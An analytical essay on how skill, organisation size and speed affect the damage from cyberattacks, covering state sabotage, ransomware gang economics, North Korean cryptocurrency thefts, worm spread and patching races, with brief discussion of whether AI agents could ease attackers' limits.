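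Several cases fit this theory well. In 2014, hackers had only two or three months to prepare an attack on Ukraine's election commission. They overlooked its backups, and staff restored the system before election day. NotPetya was fast and enormous, but its makers lost control of it. Sandworm took 12 months over its successor, BadRabbit, made the damage reversible and stopped the software from spreading automatically. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets. Stuxnet was powerful and precise, but slow.

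The 2016 grid attack fits the theory less well. Sandworm worked on it for 31 months, which should have given the group plenty of control, yet the attack failed because of a basic mistake. Maschmeyer counts this as support for the theory because the more ambitious attack was slower and less controlled. But if a slow attack supports the theory whether or not the attackers had control, five cases are unlikely to refute it.

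Some attacks on Iran combined high intensity with a great deal of control. Bahrami and colleagues describe how hackers disabled about 80 per cent of the country's 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021, deliberately sparing some and warning the emergency services. They disabled about 70 per cent of the stations again in December 2023, although Iran had two years to improve its defences. In 2022 they spilled molten steel and started a fire at a steelworks, after using the plant's cameras to check that nobody was in danger.

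They may have been slow to prepare, as the trilemma predicts, but nobody has published how long they took. Even after slow preparation, hackers with reliable hidden access can wait for years and then attack within hours of an order. Maschmeyer measures speed from the start of the work, while Bahrami and colleagues measure it from the decision to attack, so they can disagree about whether the same operation was fast.

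The trilemma doesn't imply that skill has low returns, because it describes the choices open to an attacker with a given level of skill. A more skilled attacker might get more speed, intensity and control at once. Maschmeyer's evidence against this is that Sandworm, one of the world's most skilled groups, had seven years to improve its methods and still faced the same trade-offs. He allows for rare exceptions for hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky.

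Maschmeyer also judges attacks by whether they helped Russia achieve its goals, which is separate from how much damage they did. NotPetya cost companies billions of dollars without changing Ukraine's pro-European course. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argues that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. Even if that is true, an attack that fails to coerce a government can still greatly harm the country's economy.

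### Why every site costs extra

A worm can use the same exploit on millions of similar computers, but sabotaging machinery usually takes separate work at each site. The hackers have to understand the physical process as well as the computers that control it. Slayton (2017) explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that engineers often pass on this knowledge without writing it down. So hackers can't simply steal it from a computer. States need spies on the ground to learn details such as how a plant controls the pressure in its centrifuges, which is expensive and risky.

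The attacker also has to keep this knowledge up to date. Bellovin notes that a small change in a target's software or settings can make a prepared attack useless. An attacker can adapt by monitoring the target for years, but this is expensive, especially with many targets.

Suppose a set of attack tools costs $10 million and each site requires another $5 million of spying, testing and monitoring. Attacking one site then costs $15 million, attacking ten costs $60 million and attacking 100 costs $510 million. If every site is equally valuable, going from ten sites to 100 does ten times the damage for 8.5 times the money, an elasticity of about 1.1. Damage grows roughly in proportion to spending, without the sudden jump that comes when a worm's exploit starts to work. If the attacker chooses the most valuable or easiest sites first, damage grows more slowly.

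More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose that the defenders at each site have a 2 per cent chance of finding the hackers in a given year, and that one discovery leads every site to remove them. An attacker hiding in ten sites has an 82 per cent chance of keeping access to all of them for a year, but with 100 sites the chance is only 13 per cent. The average number of sites the attacker can still use after a year is about eight when starting with ten, 18 with 50 and 13 with 100, so expanding beyond about 50 sites lowers the average.

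Real defenders may be less alert than this. All the Ukrainian companies that lost power in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and none of them acted on it.

Experience can also make later attacks cheaper. Smeets's *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* lists several reasons, including practice, specialised staff and the reuse of old code. But better defences push costs back up, and states have to keep replacing tools that patches have made useless. States also struggle to recruit and keep good people, who can earn far more in the private sector. A military cyber commander told one conference that staffing was the main problem.

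Attackers can avoid most of the work per site if many sites depend on one system. The hackers in Iran disabled thousands of petrol stations through their payment systems, and the Viasat attackers reached tens of thousands of modems through one management network. Neither attack required separate knowledge of each station or modem. Skill at finding shared systems may therefore add far more damage than skill at sabotaging one well-protected plant.

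### Unable or unwilling

Another explanation for the low damage is that states could do much more but choose not to. Valeriano argues that states generally show restraint in cyberspace and rarely attempt attacks that use massive resources or cause serious harm. A state that blacks out a rival's capital risks a similar attack on its own grid, or a military response. It may also want to save its best exploits for a war, or keep using them to spy, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

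Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because states then want to hurt a rival without starting a war. They therefore choose attacks that do limited damage. If this is right, the record of past attacks is a biased sample, because it leaves out the attacks that would show what these states are capable of.

The SolarWinds attack is strong evidence that skilled state attackers can do more damage than they choose to. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The White House later said that the spies had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 per cent of those customers. NotPetya's makers had used the same kind of access to destroy data, and the SolarWinds hackers could probably have done so at thousands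 of organisations, including parts of the American government. They chose instead to keep reading their targets' messages, and nobody caught them until December.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, about as many as RAND assumes for its highest level of attacker. As with other espionage, loss records leave out the value of the stolen secrets to Russia and the harm their theft did to the United States.

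Espionage also avoids some of the problems that limit sabotage, because spies usually don't need to succeed on a particular day or repeat the operation once they have the information they wanted. Skilled attackers can therefore steal a lot of information even when the same skill would let them destroy little.

However, restraint doesn't explain every disappointing attack. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's election commission wanted to disrupt the vote and failed. In 2016, Sandworm built software that could damage grid equipment but made a mistake in using it. Some analysts think Sandworm was only testing the software, but Maschmeyer considers it very unlikely that anyone would spend years on an attack and risk exposing their methods just for a test. Both cases show a limit on ability, at least for that group at that time.

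The 2022 invasion is harder to interpret. Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had little reason to limit its cyberattacks. Their weak results suggest that its hackers couldn't do much better at short notice against a prepared defender. But Russia could destroy a power station with a missile, without spending months studying the station's control system, and it may have assigned its best hackers to intelligence because that was more useful. The war is good evidence that hacking was a poor substitute for missiles, but weaker evidence about the most damage hackers could do for a state that had no missiles.

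### Whether AI removes the limit

Bahrami and colleagues accept that cyberattacks have had little strategic effect so far, but attribute this to a shortage of human labour. People can study only so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many operations at once. They argue that AI agents could find new vulnerabilities continuously, so a state could use one exploit without losing its ability to attack. The agents could watch every target and restore access whenever something changed. By working faster and on more targets, they could ease the trade-off between speed, intensity and control. They could also repeat attacks until temporary damage became permanent in practice, giving the attacker the power to coerce other governments.

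The claim about vulnerabilities has the best support, though it comes from tests and not from state operations. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, some of which other people had already searched extensively with fuzzers. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Bahrami and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more for now, because attackers need only one way in and face fewer rules about how they use AI. (Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for cyberattacks and tests of defences.)

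The attacks on Iran support the claim that a state can keep hidden access and use it when it chooses, but they are much weaker evidence that AI is the decisive factor. The first petrol station attack and the steelworks attack both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bahrami and colleagues argue that monitoring so many targets at once exceeds human capacity, but they cite only AI systems that process intelligence and choose bombing targets, and give no evidence that AI maintained the access to Iranian networks.

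None of the cases supports the claim that attackers can outpace recovery, which would require them to disable equipment faster than crews can repair it. If hackers disable ten substations a day and crews can repair 12, the grid keeps recovering. At 15 a day, the backlog grows by three a day and reaches 90 after a month. That 50 per cent increase in pace would turn short outages into a lasting one, so extra speed would add a great deal of damage around that point. But Ukraine's two blackouts were a year apart, and Iran's two petrol station attacks were 26 months apart. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic campaign that relied on AI. None of these attacks forced a government to give way.

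In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI makes attackers more efficient without making the best of them more effective. He says that current models are good at detecting patterns but poor at the original, deceptive work that difficult attacks require. In his view, AI therefore helps low-skilled attackers most and favours defenders when the stakes are high. One of his examples is a Chinese state operation in 2025 in which Claude did most of the work. The attackers tried about 30 targets and broke into only a few.

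That failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how human hackers would have done against the same targets. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the limits of their skill then are a poor basis for forecasts. Even without making attackers more skilled, AI can increase damage by letting them attack more targets. A team that breaks into one target in ten will break into ten times as many if AI lets it attack ten times as many similar targets.

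Greater efficiency matters for sabotage too, because labour makes up much of the cost of attacking each site. In the earlier example, attacking 100 sites cost $510 million. If AI made the tools free and cut the cost per site from $5 million to $500,000, the same campaign would cost $50 million, which many more states could afford. But if half of the original cost per site paid for spies and engineers' unwritten knowledge, which AI couldn't replace, the campaign would still cost at least $250 million, however good the AI became at hacking.

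## Whether larger and better-organised criminal groups do more damage

Ransomware gangs want money, whereas state hackers often hold back or have other aims. Victims pay the gangs in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public, so researchers can trace part of what the gangs earn. For one gang, they also have internal messages about staff and wages. These records allow a rough test of how much more a gang earns, and how much more harm it does, when it has more people.

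### A gang with a payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. It declared support for Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by leaking its chat logs. For *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read 168,624 of the messages and followed payments through the 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak.

Conti worked much like a software company. Salaried staff wrote the malicious software, ran the servers and recruited new people, partly through ordinary job sites. Some employees didn't know what their employer did. Affiliates carried out attacks with Conti's software in return for a share of each ransom.

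Nobody has published a reliable headcount. The logs contain 463 aliases, but some people may have used several, and some were affiliates. One manager listed a team of 81 people with a monthly wage bill of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. At that rate, the $21.9 million in salaries that Gray and colleagues traced would have paid about 600 people for the 20 months the logs cover. Managers earned far more (one received $1.2 million), so the group probably employed fewer people, perhaps a few hundred.

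Conti doesn't seem to have paid extra for technical skill. The manager's 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, earned about $1,460 a month on average. The four people who gathered information from public sources earned about $2,250.

Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti, against $31.2 million in costs. The ransoms come to about $168,000 per alias over roughly two years. They also cite a much higher estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, which put Conti's income at $180 million in 2021 alone, or about $389,000 per alias.

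The salaried staff didn't get all of this, because affiliates usually kept most of a ransom. Gray and colleagues identified $57.4 million of the payments partly by how the money was split between two wallets, and Conti most often took 20 per cent of a split payment. If Conti kept 20 per cent of those payments and all of the other payments, it received about $32 million, which barely covers its recorded costs. Under Chainalysis's estimate, it would have made a substantial profit.

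Revenue per member is an average, so it doesn't measure how much one more member adds. To measure that, researchers would need to compare gangs of different sizes. Conti's $180 million was up to 30 per cent of all the ransom payments that Chainalysis had then found for 2021, when about 50 gangs were active. So Conti earned perhaps 15 times as much as the average gang. If it also had 15 times as many staff, its revenue was only proportional to its size, but nobody knows how many people the other gangs employed.

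Conti's collapse is a better test. The leak exposed its infrastructure and people, and former members moved to smaller gangs or new brands such as Black Basta and Royal. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* counts the victims that gangs name on "leak sites", where they threaten to publish stolen data. The count fell only 4 per cent in 2022, then rose 89 per cent in 2023.

Ransom payments rose too. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received reports of about $1.1 billion in payments for 2023, 77 per cent more than in 2022 and the highest total it had recorded. If Conti's several hundred people had been far more productive under one management than in small teams, its breakup should have reduced the total for longer. The war had disrupted gangs in 2022, so the rebound looks larger than it was. Even so, payments could reach a record without one big organisation.

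Large gangs also risk betrayal by any of their employees, a risk that small gangs mostly avoid. A disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials six months before the leak that destroyed it. The US government later offered a $10 million reward for information on its members.

A small gang can also buy much of what Conti did in-house. Specialists called access brokers break into companies and sell the access. According to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, though full control of a large company's network still costs much more.

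Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists for victims, reports in *Patch Management Goes From Hard to Ludicrous in the Agentic AI Era* (2026) that attackers working alone accounted for 13 per cent of its cases in early 2026, the same share as the busiest gang. Big gangs aren't driving out small ones across the wider market either. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the ten most active groups made up less than half of the activity that the security company Check Point observed in the third quarter of 2026.

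### More gangs and more victims

Orange's counts cover the whole market since 2020. The full-year figures for 2025 come from an interview with Charl van der Walt, Orange's head of security research, in *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, Financial Times, 2026).

| Year | Active groups | Victims | Victims per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 1,497 | 45 |
| 2021 | 51 | 2,268 | 44 |
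| 2022 | 41 | 2,169 | 53 |
| 2023 | 57 | 4,092 | 72 |
| 2024 | 76 | 4,478 | 59 |
| 2025 | 114 | About 7,100 | 62 |

From 2020 to 2025, the number of groups rose about 3.5-fold and the number of victims about 4.7-fold, an elasticity of about 1.3. But victims grew faster than groups only before 2024. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of groups doubled while the number of victims rose by 74 per cent, an elasticity of 0.8. The number of victims has continued to grow since, with 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026.

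The number of groups is a crude measure of staff. A gang that splits in two increases the count without adding any people, and Orange warns that some of the new groups may be old ones under new names. Shared tools and affiliates who work for several gangs could also raise the number of victims per group, even if each person achieved no more.

A more serious problem with the victim counts is that leak sites list more victims when fewer pay, because a victim who pays quickly may never appear on them. Coveware's average yearly payment rate has fallen from 77 per cent to 24 per cent, according to *Cyber Extortion Review*, published by Veeam, which owns Coveware. If gangs listed only the victims who refused to pay, the share of victims listed would have risen from 23 to 76 per cent, and the same number of attacks would have produced more than three times as many listings.

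That is an extreme case, because gangs also list some victims who pay, and some repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites. Still, much of the apparent growth could come from victims' refusal to pay. FinCEN's counts, which rely on reports from financial institutions, grew much more slowly. They imply about 1,200 incidents in 2022, 1,512 in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024.

### More victims without more money

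Ransom payments haven't kept up with either count. Chainalysis traced $892 million in ransoms in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, though it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024. The 2025 payment total was also somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, even though gangs listed almost five times as many victims in 2025 as in 2020.

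A gang's takings are the product of three things:

takings = victims × share who pay × average payment

The share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 63.8 per cent in 2024 to 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If those rates apply to the claimed victims, the number who paid fell by about a third, even though the number of victims rose by 50 per cent. Total payments fell by only 8 per cent, so the average payment would have risen by about 36 per cent.

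A small set of cases from the security company GuidePoint shows the same pattern a year later. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 18 in the same quarter of 2025. Six clients (21 per cent) paid, down from nine (half) the year before, but the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Total payments fell from about $2.2 million to about $1.9 million.

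Whether this counts as falling returns depends on why fewer victims pay. If companies have become better at recovering, gangs of any size could be earning less from each attack, even if their income still grew in proportion to the number of people they attacked. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of victims, supports this explanation. Two thirds of victims whose data the attackers had locked restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year.

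The other explanation is that gangs have already attacked the best targets and are left with worse ones, which would be a true case of falling returns. Orange found that the number of small victims grew faster than the total in the year to September 2025, while the number of large ones grew more slowly. Corsin Camichel, whose site eCrime.ch supplied the victim counts, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns". Both explanations are probably partly right, and the totals aren't enough to separate them.

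Not every source shows that fewer victims are paying. In the Sophos survey, 48 per cent of victims with locked data paid, close to the average of the previous four years. The consultancy S-RM found that the share of victims who paid rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. The figures differ partly because Sophos looked at locked data, while many gangs now only steal data and threaten to publish it. Backups don't protect companies from that threat, but companies can refuse to pay if they don't trust the criminals to delete the data.

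The year after Conti's collapse is the main exception to the flat trend in payments. By FinCEN's figures, incidents rose by about a quarter from 2022 to 2023 while payments rose by 77 per cent, an elasticity of payments to incidents of about 2.5. One such year doesn't establish a rule when several others were flat or falling, especially since the gangs had taken in unusually little in 2022.

Access to victims' networks has become cheaper, and there are more gangs than ever. If breaking in were the main limit on extortion, takings should have risen a great deal, but they have not. The main limit now seems to be persuading victims to pay, and hiring more hackers does little to help with that.

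### What victims lose

Ransoms are only a small part of the damage. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding the ransom, 11 per cent more than a year earlier. If that average applied to the 7,100 victims Orange counted in 2025, recovery would have cost about $12 billion, almost 15 times the ransoms Chainalysis traced. Many victims on leak sites are small firms, which probably have lower costs than the companies in the survey, so the real multiple could be well below 15.

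With 50 per cent more victims and an 11 per cent higher recovery cost for each, total recovery costs would have risen by about two thirds, while ransoms fell slightly. Even if the number of attacks had grown by only 10 per cent, recovery costs would have risen by more than a fifth. Measuring the growth of damage by criminals' earnings would therefore miss most of it.

Refusing to pay a ransom can increase the damage from a single attack. Two casino companies, Caesars and MGM, suffered attacks within days of each other in 2023. Caesars paid $15 million, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that MGM paid nothing and estimated its damage at more than $100 million.

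Some of the costliest attacks on companies needed little technical skill. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to get into the American payment processor Change Healthcare through a remote-access page that had no second login check. Andrew Witty, then head of its parent company, described the break-in to Congress and confirmed a ransom of $22 million. Even the parent company's own forecast of its costs, $1.6 billion, was about 73 times the ransom.

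In 2025 hackers from Scattered Spider, a loose network known for impersonating employees on the phone, attacked the retailer Marks & Spencer. The company said the hackers got in by deceiving people at an outside contractor, and it expected the attack to cost about £300 million in operating profit. Chainalysis also mentions hundreds of millions of pounds in lost market value. Adding the two figures would count some of the damage twice, because share prices fall partly in anticipation of lost profit.

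The attack on Jaguar Land Rover the same year did about $2.5 billion of damage, three times what all the world's ransomware gangs took in 2025. Less is publicly known about how those attackers got in, so the attack is weaker evidence about skill. But like the other two, it was so costly because it stopped a business that many others depended on. A gang with ten times Conti's payroll might not have done the company more harm, because its production lines had already stopped.

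With more staff, a gang could attack more companies like Jaguar Land Rover if it could find them, but most victims are nothing like that company. If one attack in 1,000 stops a business worth billions to others, a gang that carries out 5,000 attacks can expect to cause five such shutdowns, while one that carries out 500 will most likely cause none. Adding staff could therefore raise expected damage roughly in proportion, even if the gang's income stays flat. This would not hold if the extra attacks fell on smaller firms, as they seem to have done recently.

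### Why criminals buy so little skill

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm by registering its kill switch, told the Financial Times why most attacks involve little skill. "Most attackers don't get points for style," he said, so they won't spend time and money on zero-days if phishing gets them in for free. Allodi and colleagues similarly found that mass attackers keep using old exploits for as long as they work. The skill seen in cybercrime therefore reflects what criminals need, which could be well below what they could hire.

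The Silent Ransom Group phones and emails senior partners at American law firms, tricks them into giving it access to their computers, and threatens to publish what it steals. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) says the groups targeting these lawyers aren't using sophisticated technical methods. They also don't need to move through a network, because they only need access to the partner's laptop.

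The group nonetheless took enough money to distort the statistics. In the second quarter of 2026 the average ransom among Coveware's clients nearly tripled to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) attributes the gap between average and median mainly to a handful of very large payments for stolen data, many of them from law firms. The group earned more by choosing victims with valuable secrets than it would have by writing better code. Herley's point that attackers struggle to identify profitable victims applies less here, because law firms publish their partners' names, phone numbers and specialities.

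Cl0p is the best-known gang to follow the opposite strategy. It buys a zero-day in software that many companies use to store or transfer files, steals as much data as possible before anyone notices, and then extorts each company separately. It has done this five times. The exploit for the first campaign, in 2021, reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the more than 100 victims paid, and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

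If the exploit cost $300,000 and brought in $30 million, Cl0p earned $100 for every dollar it spent on skill. So skill can be an excellent investment when a single exploit reaches hundreds of companies at once, as it was with the worms that used EternalBlue. Cl0p's campaign against users of the file-transfer software Cleo accounted for about 18 per cent of the victims Orange recorded in the first quarter of 2025. But Coveware argues that such campaigns are becoming less effective because victims are less willing to pay. The exploit still multiplies the number of victims, each of whom has to find out what the gang took, but the gang's income no longer grows to the same degree.

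Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes an extortion market that has split in two. Some gangs attack many mid-sized companies at low cost and demand relatively small ransoms. Akira, for example, set records for the number of attacks in the summer of 2025 by repeatedly exploiting one vulnerability, and a higher-than-average share of its victims paid. Other gangs spend heavily on attacking a few large companies. Both approaches can make money, which suggests that the return to skill in extortion depends on how much one victim can pay and how many victims the same work can reach.

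### Thefts worth billions

North Korea is the clearest case of an attacker that uses a state's resources to make money. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency directly, so they don't have to persuade anyone to pay. Chainalysis attributes 20 thefts worth about $660 million to them in 2023 and 47 worth $1.34 billion in 2024. The total doubled because the number of thefts more than doubled, while the average theft fell from $33 million to $29 million.

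In 2025 the hackers stole about $2 billion in fewer thefts than before. Roughly three quarters of it came from the exchange Bybit, which lost $1.5 billion in February. That theft brought in almost twice as much as all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. Because a few very large thefts now make up most of the total, one year's average is a poor measure of how skilled the thieves have become.

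On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was probably worth more than all the ransoms that gangs had collected from 2020 to 2025 combined. Binance held billions in one place, so this one theft brought in tens of thousands of times what North Korea had earned nine years earlier from WannaCry, most of whose victims paid nothing.

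Ransomware can do damage many times larger than the attacker's income, but in a theft the victim's loss initially equals the attacker's gain. Binance said it was covering the losses with company funds, according to The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026), so much of the loss moved from customers to the company. The thieves may end up with much less than they stole. They spent days converting the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, while the FBI published their addresses and asked exchanges to block them. For a theft this large, laundering the money could limit attackers more than stealing it does.

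Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop as the way in. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's later investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews used as bait and the hijacking of an AI tool. Conti's recruiters had also used deception, hiding the nature of the job from some of the people they hired.

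Some accounts of the Binance theft treated the hijacked tool as a sign that AI had given the thieves new powers. The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026). He argued that the tool belonged to Binance, that its presence was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled. Instead, Binance would have increased the damage attackers could do with their existing skills by adding a powerful new system that an intruder could turn against it.

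## Whether faster attacks do more damage

Security companies regularly publish how many minutes or days attackers take, and falling times make alarming headlines. The times variously measure how fast malware copies itself from machine to machine, how fast an intruder moves through a victim's network, and how soon attackers start using a newly disclosed flaw. In each case, extra speed mostly adds damage by letting the attacker act before a defender does. The hackers who robbed Binance, by contrast, spent months preparing, and the wait does not seem to have hurt them.

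### A worm that outran everyone

On 25 January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm began infecting machines that ran Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes the worm was sending so much traffic that it overloaded the networks, which slowed its spread. Within ten minutes it had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

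Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long as Slammer, but it infected roughly 359,000 machines, almost five times as many. The number of vulnerable machines limited Slammer's spread. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and owners who had not installed it by then were not going to do so within ten minutes.

Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At the Slammer worm's early rate, that takes a little over two minutes, and a worm twice as fast would have infected the same machines in half the time. WannaCry was different because a researcher triggered its kill switch after seven hours. Its infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, so it had time for about six doublings. A worm twice as fast would have had time for about six more, enough in principle to infect 57 times as many machines.

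Slammer's speed did cause harm in another way. The worm carried nothing destructive, but the traffic from its rapid spread overloaded networks, which put cash machines out of action and disrupted flights. A slower version could have infected just as many machines with hardly anyone noticing.

There is no good series of worm speeds after 2003. Major worms became rare, and researchers mostly measured the early ones by watching traffic to unused internet addresses. That method misses a worm like NotPetya, which spread inside company networks.

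### Intruders who move within half an hour

The best-known measure of an intruder's speed is CrowdStrike's breakout time, the time between breaking into one machine and moving to another in the same network. The security company's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

The table shows every other year of that series alongside two others from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* contains Mandiant's latest figures. "Time to exploit" is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. "Time to detection" is the median time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed them.

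| Year | Breakout time | Time to exploit | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 hours (all attackers) | 63 days (2018–19) | 56 days |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 32 days (2021–22) | 21 days |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 5 days | 10 days |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 7 days before the patch | 14 days |

Breakout times cover only the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw among customers of its software. The early figures also mix criminals with state hackers, who used to be much faster. In 2018, Russian state hackers averaged about 19 minutes and criminals nearly ten hours. The overall average rose in 2019 because criminals made up more of the cases, so the rise doesn't show that either group slowed down.

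Mandiant's cases are serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so they don't include intrusions that a security team stopped within minutes. A fall in time to detection could mean that defenders have become more alert, or that more of the intruders are ransomware gangs, who reveal the intrusion themselves by leaving a ransom note.

Even with those problems, 14 days is far longer than 29 minutes. If a company takes two weeks to notice an intruder, it makes no difference whether the intruder needed 98 minutes or 29 to reach a second machine. The speed-up matters to a company whose security team reacts in, say, an hour, because that team would have stopped the average criminal of 2021 on the first machine but would be too late in 2025. A further drop to five minutes would matter only to companies that can respond in less than half an hour, probably by having software disconnect machines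 automatically.

Losses have risen much less than attackers' speed. Between 2019 and 2024 the average breakout time fell to about one-eleventh of its earlier length, while Verizon's median insurance claim rose by 80 per cent, or about 46 per cent after inflation. Taken at face value, the inflation-adjusted figures imply an elasticity of losses with respect to speed of about 0.16. In the following year breakout times fell by another 40 per cent, and the ransoms that Chainalysis traced fell by 8 per cent.

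These comparisons can't isolate the effect of speed. Defenders were buying better detection software throughout, which may have forced intruders to speed up. If so, losses might have fallen had attackers stayed slow, and the true return to speed is higher than 0.16. The figures do rule out the possibility that halving the time doubles the damage.

### The race between exploit and patch

The average time to exploit in 2025 was minus one week, meaning that attacks came a week before the patch on average. Most attacks could still have come after the patch, because a few very early ones can make the average negative. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth flaw 90 days before it, the average is about minus seven days, but anyone who patches within a day is safe from nine of the ten attacks.

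The measure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Exploitation of flaws from recent years looks faster than it will turn out to be, because a flaw from 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 isn't in the data yet.

The damage depends on how quickly attackers act compared with the people installing patches. In July 2026 researchers disclosed "wp2shell", a flaw in the website software WordPress. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attackers began targeting it shortly after the announcement, although the first attempts on Ullrich's decoy servers only checked whether a site was vulnerable. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* gives a rare measurement of how quickly defenders responded. When the flaw became public, 25 per cent of organisations using WordPress were exposing a vulnerable server to the internet, and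 within 24 hours that had fallen to 10 per cent.

Suppose the exposed share goes on falling by 60 per cent a day. An attacker who has a working exploit after t days, and can then reach every exposed machine at once, will hit

share of the original targets = 0.4^t

The elasticity of victims with respect to the attacker's speed is 0.92 × t, where t is the number of days the attacker needs. A 1% increase in speed therefore brings about 6.4% more victims for an attacker who needs a week, about 0.9% more for one who needs a day, and 0.04% more for one who needs an hour.

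Most owners are slower than this. The next table adds a second group, which takes 30 days to patch half of its machines.

| Exploit ready after | Quick patchers still exposed | Slow patchers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 40% | 98% |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 85% |
| 1 month | Almost none | 50% |
| 3 months | None | 13% |

Cutting the time an attacker needs from a week to an hour yields almost 600 times as many victims among defenders who patch quickly. Among those who patch slowly, it adds less than a fifth, because most of them are still exposed after a week. Golden Gate Institute notes that the fastest attackers can target the slowest defenders. Attackers who do so may already have made most of the gains available from speed.

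The ransomware spikes that one of the Institute's panellists described, which end within a couple of weeks for want of vulnerable victims, fit this picture. If the gangs finished in two days instead, they would mostly hit the same organisations sooner. They would gain only those that would have patched in the meantime. (The damage could still rise somewhat, because a thousand victims in two days would have to compete for the same recovery specialists.)

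A gang that already runs out of victims for each exploit would gain much more from getting new exploits twice as often than from using each one twice as fast.

### What happened with PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, gave attackers nearly every advantage in such a race. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. With some help from AI, a team at the company Calif then built working exploits that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October.

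The exploit didn't stay completely secret. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried it on one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker learned of it, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Several other attackers tried it in the early hours of 21 October.

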